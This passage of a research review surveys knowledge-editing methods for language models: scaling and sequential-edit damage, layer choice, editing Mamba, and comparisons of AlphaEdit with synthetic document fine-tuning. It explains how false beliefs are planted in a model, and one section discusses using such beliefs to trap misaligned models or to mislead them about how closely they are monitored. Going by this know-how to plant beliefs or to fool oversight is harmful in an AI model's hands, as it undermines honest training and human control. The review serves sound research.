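The same study edited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both models' MMLU scores were well above chance, so a decline in those scores is more meaningful. The study again applied the edits one at a time, even with MEMIT.

| Editor | Number of edits | MMLU, Llama-2-7B | MMLU, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4587 | 0.6233 |
| ROME | 20 | 0.4415 | 0.6153 |
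| | 50 | 0.2701 | 0.3864 |
| | 100 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 0.4570 | 0.6206 |
| | 100 | 0.4428 | 0.2456 |
| | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 1,000 | 0.4571 | not tested |

Li and colleagues conclude that most existing methods are suitable for no more than a few dozen updates. After they made 10,000 sequential edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a close relative of MEMIT), the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

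Some other results suggest that larger models do not withstand editing better. GPT-2 XL still gave usable answers after 1,000 MEMIT edits, while the scores of both larger models had dropped to zero by 500. PMET left Llama-2's MMLU score almost unchanged after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral's to zero after 20, although the two models are about the same size.

The study behind MEND's strong result measured only general abilities and did not check whether the edits still held, so an editor that changed nothing would have scored just as well. Gupta and colleagues had found that models edited with MEND forgot earlier edits almost at once. MEND did cause damage, however, when Ren and colleagues used it on their DeepSeek reasoning model, whose accuracy on mathematical problems fell to zero after only ten edits.

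Edits also took longer on the larger model. On the same hardware, 100 ROME edits took about 8 minutes on GPT-2 XL and 17 on Llama-2-7B, while 100 MEMIT edits took 17 minutes on GPT-2 XL and 40 on Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues put the time for 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B at about 120 hours on one GPU. The MIT group had needed 7.4 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, though in a single batch and on different hardware.

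### Choosing a layer by trial

Applying ROME or MEMIT to a new model requires choosing which layers to edit. The MIT group had used causal tracing to choose them. Li and colleagues instead took their settings from EasyEdit, a shared software library for model editing.

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024), Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli chose which layer to edit by testing them all, citing Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not identify the best one. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B and got the best overall score at layer 1 of 32, counting from 0. Layer 1 was also best in Llama-2-7B, for which an earlier study by Yao and colleagues had suggested layer 5.

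Both layers are much earlier than the middle layers the MIT group had edited in GPT-2 XL. ROME can succeed at layers that do not hold the fact, so its success at these layers does not establish that Llama stores its facts there. The stable keys that Sun and colleagues found in an early layer of Llama-3 may also help early edits carry over to reworded prompts.

Single edits at layer 1 scored 100 on efficacy, 98.1 on generalization and about 86 on specificity with either ROME or MEMIT. The overall score of about 94 is higher than ROME's on GPT-J. But the same two sets of figures appear in the study's appendix as results for MEMIT with batches of 1,024 edits at two different settings, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The figures more likely come from single edits, because the other settings tried with those batches scored no higher than 86.5.

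Edits to Qwen models also worked outside the component that tracing identified as most important. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found attention more important than the MLP layers in these models, yet Anand's MEMIT edits, which change only MLP weights, all passed the efficacy test.

### How many edits to make at a time on Llama-3

Yoon and colleagues then used layer 1 to compare ways of writing 4,096 facts into Llama-3, from one large batch to thousands of smaller updates. A single batch of 4,096 gave the worst overall score. Four successive batches of 1,024 gave the best, with both MEMIT and EMMET, the variant that starts from an exact constraint. Larger batches were better only at preserving facts about neighbouring subjects.

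Yang and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for MEMIT on the same model, with scores that dropped sharply as the batches got smaller. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues made at most 1,000 edits, so their largest batch was close to the size that worked best for Yoon and colleagues. They also required the model to write out the answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared the probabilities of two possible answers.

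Yoon and colleagues chose MEMIT's weight $\lambda$ using batches of 1,024, which may partly explain why that batch size performed best. The suitable value of $\lambda$ depends on how many new facts a batch contains, so batches of 4,096 might have done better with a value chosen for that size.

### Comparing the old answer with the new one

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, argue that causal tracing is a poor guide for editing because it finds the states that matter for the model's original answer, while an edit has to produce a different one. The new answer usually starts with such a low probability that tracing reveals little about it.

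They therefore followed both answers through the first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts. At each layer they converted the hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary words, as Geva and colleagues had done, and recorded the ranks of the original answer and of the answer an edit would install. The two differed in some parts of the model but not in others:

- In the low layers, at the last subject token, the original answer rose in the ranking while the new one hardly moved.
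- In the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, both answers rose steeply. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that attention brings over every answer that fits the relation.
- In the lower part of the high layers, also at the end of the prompt, the original answer became more probable while the new one fell back.

The low-layer result, from a model the MIT group had not studied, agrees with that group's account of the last subject token. Shi and colleagues add that an editor should also change the high layers, where the model promotes its old answer. Their editor, JEEP, searches for two new hidden states together, one at the last subject token and one at the end of the prompt. It then applies MEMIT's update to the low layers first and the high layers second. They report that JEEP did best in all their tests on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, with up to 10,000 edits.

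The comparison describes an unedited model, so it does not show that both places have to change. ROME adds a new answer by writing only at the subject's name, and the high layers then promote it. The second change would probably work less well on reworded questions, because its key comes from the end of the prompt and so depends on the wording. The MIT group had found that edits at later tokens generalized poorly.

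### ROME on a model without attention or MLP layers

Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a state it updates token by token, instead of using attention to draw on all earlier tokens directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested the MIT group's methods on the largest version of Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, and compared it with the Pythia model of the same size.

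Mamba has no MLP layer for ROME to rewrite. Each of its blocks adds an output $o$ to the running sum:

$$o = W_o\,(s \odot g), \qquad g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h)$$

Here $h$ is the token's hidden state and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The vector $s$ carries information from earlier tokens. The block computes it by multiplying $h$ by a third matrix, $W_a$, and passing the result through a convolution and the state update. The gate $g$ controls how much of $s$ gets through. ROME can treat any of the three matrices as a memory. For $W_o$, the key is $s \odot g$ at the last subject token and the value is $o$.

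Sen Sharma and colleagues first traced 400 facts, following Zhang and Nanda's advice to swap the subject instead of adding noise. They replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played", for example. Mamba had the same two sites as transformers, one in the early and middle layers at the last subject token and one in the late layers at the end of the prompt. The state $s$ mattered only at the late site, like attention in a transformer. But no component was specific to the early site the way MLP outputs are in transformers. The gate came closest, though its effects were very weak.

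They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each matrix at each layer. ROME scored well over a range of early and middle layers whichever matrix it changed. It worked best on $W_o$, although tracing had shown the gate's effects concentrated at the subject, which might have suggested $W_g$. Edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly at some middle layers, and early edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly.

Tracing was a better guide to where editing would stop working. Blocking information from the subject's tokens was especially harmful at layers 43 to 48, which suggests that Mamba passes that information to later tokens there. Edits to $W_o$ and $W_g$ generalized less well from about layer 43, probably because they came too late, like ROME's edits in GPT-J's last layer.

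Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that any model that processes text from left to right will recall facts at the end of a subject's name, because that is the first point where it can identify the subject. This would explain why such different designs show the same pattern, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because masked diffusion models, which do not always work from left to right, had the same early site.

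ROME relies on every token at a layer passing through the same down-projection matrix, but a layer in a mixture-of-experts model has several MLP blocks, called experts, each with its own matrix. Editing a fact would require finding out which experts process the subject's name, and an edit to one expert could fail in contexts where the model routes the name to another.

### False facts in a 70-billion-parameter model

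*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested editing on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is more than three times the size of GPT-NeoX. The researchers wanted to know whether an edited model would treat a false fact as it treats its genuine knowledge, which they thought could be useful for AI safety. The project came from a research fellowship at Anthropic, with partners at several other institutions.

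They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible news from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent events or technical knowledge. The most extreme, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. These descriptions remove some of the uncertainty about what an edit should imply, because they can specify, for example, whether a new law of gravity changes the length of the year.

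The comparison covered three methods. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing they used AlphaEdit, after splitting each description into single-sentence claims with a subject, an old object and a new one. In the cake example, the usual baking temperature changes from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit. The remaining method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

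1. A language model plans many kinds of document that would exist if the fact were true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It writes them, then criticises and revises them.
2. The researchers put a fixed marker in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brings up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions.
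3. They fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, using LoRA.

The tests were far more demanding than CounterFact's. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model applied the fact in related tasks by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it maintained the fact when challenged by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

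AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it. Prompted models applied the new fact widely but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents applied most facts widely and kept to them when challenged, though the most implausible facts remained fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

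In a separate test of six of the facts on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, also had almost no effect on how often it kept to the false fact. In the cake example, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350 degrees, but it still settled on 450.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations. In the 70B model, these probes generally classified facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents as true, except for the most implausible ones. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 real facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the plausible news items and three of the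 five false claims about earlier events. Detecting a false fact does not prove that the model represents the fact as false, since the probe may be responding to quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their having more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

AlphaEdit did not work well on a 70B model, but these results do not show that the model's size was the cause. Slocum and colleagues did not report the same AlphaEdit tests on a small model, and many of the failures resemble those on models a tenth as large. After ROME edits, GPT-J also recalled new facts that it could not use in a chain of reasoning. Splitting one description into many claims also produces several edits about the same subject, and Liu, Si and colleagues found such edits to be fragile in a 7B model. Ren and colleagues saw AlphaEdit deteriorate on 7B and 8B models when the edits described events with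 several people and attributes instead of single facts.

The comparison is also uneven, because AlphaEdit received a list of short claims while fine-tuning had 40,000 documents for each fact. Slocum and colleagues did, though, try variations of every method and report the best they found. They also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description. That variety may be why fine-tuning did so well here after doing badly as a baseline in 2022, when the MIT group trained a single layer on the edit statement alone.

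### What changed besides size

Models of the same size can respond very differently to editing depending on how they were trained. Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model with the same architecture and number of parameters. After sequential AlphaEdit edits, the average score across efficacy, generalization, specificity and related questions was 35.5 for the Llama model and 24.2 for the reasoning model. In some cases the edited reasoning model gave the right next word, then returned to the old fact as it reasoned, or produced a made-up explanation that kept its answer coherent. An editor that optimises the first few words of an answer does not directly control a long chain of reasoning.

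The effect of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, is less clear. Li and colleagues report that it slows the damage from editing, but their figures are mixed. After 100 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 0.1884 on MMLU and the ordinary one scored 0. After 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned model scored 0 and the ordinary one 0.2456. The ROME results for the tuned Llama-2 hardly differ from those for the ordinary version. A single edit appears to lower the tuned model's score on mathematical problems from 0.2032 to 0.1531, exactly the ordinary model's score after one edit. Li and colleagues may have tested the ordinary model twice by mistake.

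Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety. After 50 ROME edits, the tuned Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 0.3917 to 0.2644. But its MMLU score also fell, so the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy could be part of a general decline. After 100 edits, the models could no longer answer ordinary questions, yet some safety scores improved. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the disruption of the models' knowledge.

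Changes in testing can also look like effects of newer models. Yang and colleagues' stricter scoring alone sharply lowered ROME's results on Llama-3-8B, so a low score under free generation is no evidence that Llama-3 is harder to edit than GPT-J was under the original tests. Ren and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B, and retrieval again did better than weight editing.

The table lists the largest model in each study, including the two largest tests from 2021 and 2022.

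| Largest model | Method | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | MEND | Edit success of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for fine-tuning | Mitchell and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | MEMIT | 97.2 per cent efficacy after 10,000 edits in one batch | Meng and colleagues |
| Pythia-12B | ROME | Near zero on MMLU after 10 sequential edits | Li and colleagues |
| Pythia-12B | MEMIT | MMLU still at guessing level after 100 sequential edits, as before editing | Li and colleagues |
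| Llama-3-8B | ROME, MEMIT | Overall score of about 94 for single edits at layer 1 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Mamba-2.8b | ROME | High scores at a range of early and middle layers | Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | JEEP | Best of the editors compared, according to its inventors | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | Several weight editors | Retrieval did better | Ren and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | AlphaEdit | Edits rarely carried over to related tasks | Slocum and colleagues |
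| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Synthetic document fine-tuning | Most facts carried over and withstood challenge, except the least plausible | Slocum and colleagues |

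## What working on small open models made possible and what it missed

The MIT group ran its MEMIT experiments on workstations. GPT-J fitted on a single NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. GPT-NeoX needed two cards, one with 48 gigabytes to run the model and a slightly smaller one for the editing calculations. Its 20 billion parameters take up about 40 gigabytes at two bytes each, which left little room on the first card for anything else.

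OpenAI and EleutherAI let anyone download the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-J for free. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported both ROME and MEMIT with AI alignment grants, and the Israel Science Foundation also helped fund both. ROME received additional money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The MEMIT paper connects its results to AI safety only in general terms. Meng and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of networks would lead to more transparent ways to "edit, control, and audit models".

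### What outsiders could do with the code

Meng and colleagues published their code, the CounterFact data and interactive notebooks, so critics could start from the same model, facts and program. Hase and colleagues did this when they compared tracing and editing on GPT-J, and they released their own code too. Gupta and colleagues found the two mismatched keys in ROME by checking the released code against the published formula. The formula was correct, so they could not have found the mismatch from it alone. By contrast, Meng and colleagues could not test SERAC because its code was not yet public.

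Shared code can also spread mistakes, and many later studies used the EasyEdit library. When Ripa and Davies (2026) used it in *CounterMoral*, a study of editing moral judgements, MEND gave unexpectedly poor results. They suspected an error in the implementation and dropped the method. If they had reported the scores, readers might have blamed MEND for what may have been a fault in the software.

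### The models on which the faults appeared

The table sorts the main faults by the size of the model in an early demonstration of each.

| Fault | Model | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND edits spread to similar subjects | T5-large | 770 million | Mitchell and colleagues |
| Readers find text from a ROME-edited model less fluent | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Meng and colleagues |
| A single ROME edit can break the model | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 1.5 and 6 billion | Gupta and colleagues |
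| Models fail during long sequences of edits | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 1.5 and 6 billion | Meng and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues |
| Tracing does not identify the best layer to edit | GPT-J | 6 billion | Hase and colleagues |
| Models recall new facts but cannot chain them | GPT-J | 6 billion | Zhong and colleagues |
| Scores drop when the model has to write its own answer | Llama-2-7B-chat and others | 7 to 8 billion | Yang and colleagues |
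| Confidence becomes a worse guide when documents conflict with memory | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | Anand |
| Models give the new answer even after "is not" | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| Models write the new answer but choose another from a list | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | Gu and colleagues |
| Models return to the old fact while reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Ren and colleagues |
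| Edits do not carry over to practical tasks or withstand challenge | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | Slocum and colleagues |

Model size alone explains few of these faults. Apart from Llama 3.3, no model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters, not many more than GPT-J. The newer models differ from GPT-J mainly in their training, and most were instruction-tuned.

Some of the later tests would have worked on GPT-J too. A model needs no instruction tuning to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", or to write an answer without seeing the correct words first. But the practical tasks and challenges that Slocum and colleagues used require a model that follows instructions reasonably well, and the DeepSeek result required one that reasons at length before it answers. These studies do not show that any of the faults appears only in models with 70 billion parameters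 or more.

### Weak tests or small models

The faults may have gone unnoticed at first because the tests were weak, and model size may have had little to do with it. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Hase and colleagues used the MIT group's model, data and editor, and found the mismatch between tracing and editing results by comparing individual facts instead of averages. The edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J came from CounterFact, so anyone who had tested the edited models on other tasks in 2022 could have found the problem. Yang and colleagues lowered ROME's score on Llama-3-8B sharply by changing only the test.

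The measurement problem remains with better models. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an Alignment Forum post that replicates some results of synthetic document fine-tuning, argues that metrics are the core problem in changing a model's beliefs. According to the post, a language model has a collection of tendencies to behave as if it believed something, rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked.

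Small models were one reason the tests were weak, which is the best argument against the inference. Even before editing, GPT-J failed most of Zhong and colleagues' chained questions and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU, so these tests could show little damage from editing. The more demanding tests also need a second, capable model. Slocum and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet both to argue against the edited model and to judge its answers, and researchers had nothing comparable in 2022.

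Small models also made the alternatives to weight editing look worse than they were. Retrieving edits and putting them in the prompt did badly in Mitchell and colleagues' tests on small models, but outperformed weight editing in Ren and colleagues' tests on larger ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning was hardly an option in 2022, since it needs a language model that can write tens of thousands of varied and convincing documents. Stricter tests on GPT-J would have exposed many of ROME's weaknesses, but would not have reliably shown which method would work best on a more capable model.

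Weak evaluation therefore explains most of the faults in the table, and the models' limited abilities help explain why researchers underrated the alternatives. Researchers could test this directly by applying the same editor and the same demanding questions to instruction-tuned models of several sizes from one family.

### What later researchers kept

Causal tracing has had the widest influence, usually under the more general name of activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses it on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It cites the ROME paper for the technique, which is somewhat generous given Vig and colleagues' earlier work. The MIT group measured changes in the probability of the right answer, but this version can use any number calculated from the output, so it can measure effects on a robot's movements.

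*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes patching as a more rigorous test than methods that only assign importance scores to components. It pairs patching with the reverse experiment, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Restoring a clean state tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back, while corrupting it tests whether the answer depends on it. The MIT group's main traces only tested the effect of restoring clean states.

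Patching takes a lot of compute on large models because every state needs its own run, and larger models have more layers and take longer per run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends starting with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many components at once, and then checking the most promising components with exact patching.

*Agentic Large Language Models* presents patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. Patching shows what happens when someone replaces an activation under particular conditions, and Zhang and Nanda found that the result can change with the type of corruption and the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* also repeats the finding that facts are often localized in middle MLP blocks, and calls what the MIT group patched "knowledge neurons". That term comes from Dai and colleagues'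 search for individual neurons, whereas the MIT group restored the outputs of whole layers.

Researchers also still use the closed-form weight update, mostly to develop new editors. AlphaEdit, EMMET and RoSE all modify MEMIT's least-squares problem, and each still calculates the weight change directly from keys and values. CounterFact became a standard test set for both developers and critics of editing methods. Ripa and Davies copied its structure, replacing the subject, relation and object with an action, a verb and a moral judgement.

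### Belief editing at Anthropic and Apollo Research

Safety researchers could use a method that changes a model's beliefs to overwrite knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, to help set traps in which a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, or to give such a model false beliefs about how closely its developer monitors it. None of these uses would work reliably if the model merely repeated the new fact when asked about it.

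Slocum and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested editing with such uses in mind. They grouped ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit together as "mechanistic" editing and tested AlphaEdit as the representative. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they conclude that mechanistic editing does not implant genuine beliefs. Synthetic document fine-tuning, by contrast, sometimes had far-reaching effects. A model trained this way on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

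Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, writes in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that it has been using the method "quite a bit". The post cites Slocum and colleagues' results and offers advice for other researchers.

This is clear evidence against using AlphaEdit to implant detailed false beliefs, but Slocum and colleagues did not run ROME or MEMIT in the main comparison. Their preferred method also needs far more resources per fact, using tens of thousands of documents for each one, whereas a ROME edit takes seconds. A laboratory that wants to change a few important beliefs can accept that requirement, but it would be much less practical for the 10,000 separate corrections that MEMIT was meant to handle.

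### The argument for access to larger models

David Bau, who shared first authorship of the ROME paper with Kevin Meng, went on to lead the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that lets academics run experiments on the internals of much larger models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University 9 million dollars to build it (Northeastern University, *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*, 2024).

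Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, argues that even when weights are published, most academics cannot study models with more than about 100 billion parameters because of the hardware and engineering required. For example, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that NDIF set out to host, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Holding them would take 17 GPUs of the kind the MIT group used to run GPT-J.

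In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far the models that researchers study lag behind the models available. They looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent, even though much better open models were available. They infer that engineering barriers are part of the reason. They were making the case for their own service, and they filled in missing MMLU scores from similar models, but the gap is large enough that small errors would hardly matter.

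NNsight is the software through which researchers use the service. An experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that specifies which internal values to read, change or save.
2. NNsight records these operations as a graph, without running them.
3. It sends the graph to a server that already has the model in memory.
4. The server inserts the operations into the model's own computation and runs everything together.
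5. The researcher receives only the saved values.

Several people can share one copy of the model and split the cost. The main restriction is that an experiment cannot use a value to change an earlier value it was computed from, because that would make the computation circular. Causal tracing follows this rule because it copies states from one run into another.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changed the input to a down-projection matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of vector that ROME uses as a key. When they set three of its entries to 10, the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight also supports gradients and changes to weights, so in principle a researcher could run an editor through it.

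Bau also hopes that the approach will one day cover closed models, which MEND, ROME and MEMIT could not edit. An outside researcher could probe such a model on a trusted host without receiving its weights. If the host limited how much data users could download, copying a very large model would take months or years and would be easy to notice. The plan depends on companies agreeing to take part, and the first service covers only open models. NDIF now offers researchers free remote access.

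Researchers could have found most of the faults in the table without larger models. The stronger argument for access to them is that some abilities appear only in the largest models, so experiments on GPT-J cannot show anything about how those abilities work.

### The argument for small models

Other researchers choose small models deliberately. *Behemoth* (2026) uses a small model and wholly synthetic facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, which allows many more experiments than a model large enough to hold real-world knowledge would. Even in this simple setting, the results of ROME, full fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning differed notably, as did those of edits to different layers. The LACUNA experiments on the OLMo models have a related advantage, because Boglioni and colleagues could decide where a model would store its facts before it learned them.

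Findings from such experiments carried over unevenly to other models. Failures during long sequences of edits appeared in Llama-2 and Mistral as well as in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The distortion that Nishi and colleagues found in a two-layer model also appeared when they edited Llama and Mamba. Specific settings carried over much less well. The middle layers that worked in GPT-2 XL were not the best choice in Llama-3, and GPT-J was easier to edit than the models Gupta and colleagues compared it with. Researchers can therefore use a small model to find kinds of failure worth looking for elsewhere, but not to determine which layer to edit in another model or how many edits that model will withstand.

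Many researchers use small models because their equipment is limited. *CounterMoral* appeared in March 2026, but its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Ripa and Davies explain that they had a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory and could use only models that EasyEdit supported. They had finished the research in 2024 as part of an honours thesis, so the choice was less dated than it looks from the publication date. They also ran a smaller test of ROME on Llama-2-7B.

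Ripa and Davies's dataset contains more than 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. GPT-4 generated most of the material, starting with 30 broad actions for each theory and expanding each into ten specific ones. One edit makes the model complete a sentence about cheating in an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". Ripa and Davies chose such unwelcome changes because they reasoned that a method that can move a model away from its usual judgement should also be able to make the changes developers want.

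This reasoning is hard to test on GPT-2 XL. Reliability in *CounterMoral* measures whether the new judgement becomes the model's most probable completion, and ROME could already change single completions in 2022. An edited moral judgement would matter in practice if it changed the advice a model gives or how it acts on a task, but GPT-2 XL is too weak to give advice or carry out tasks dependably.
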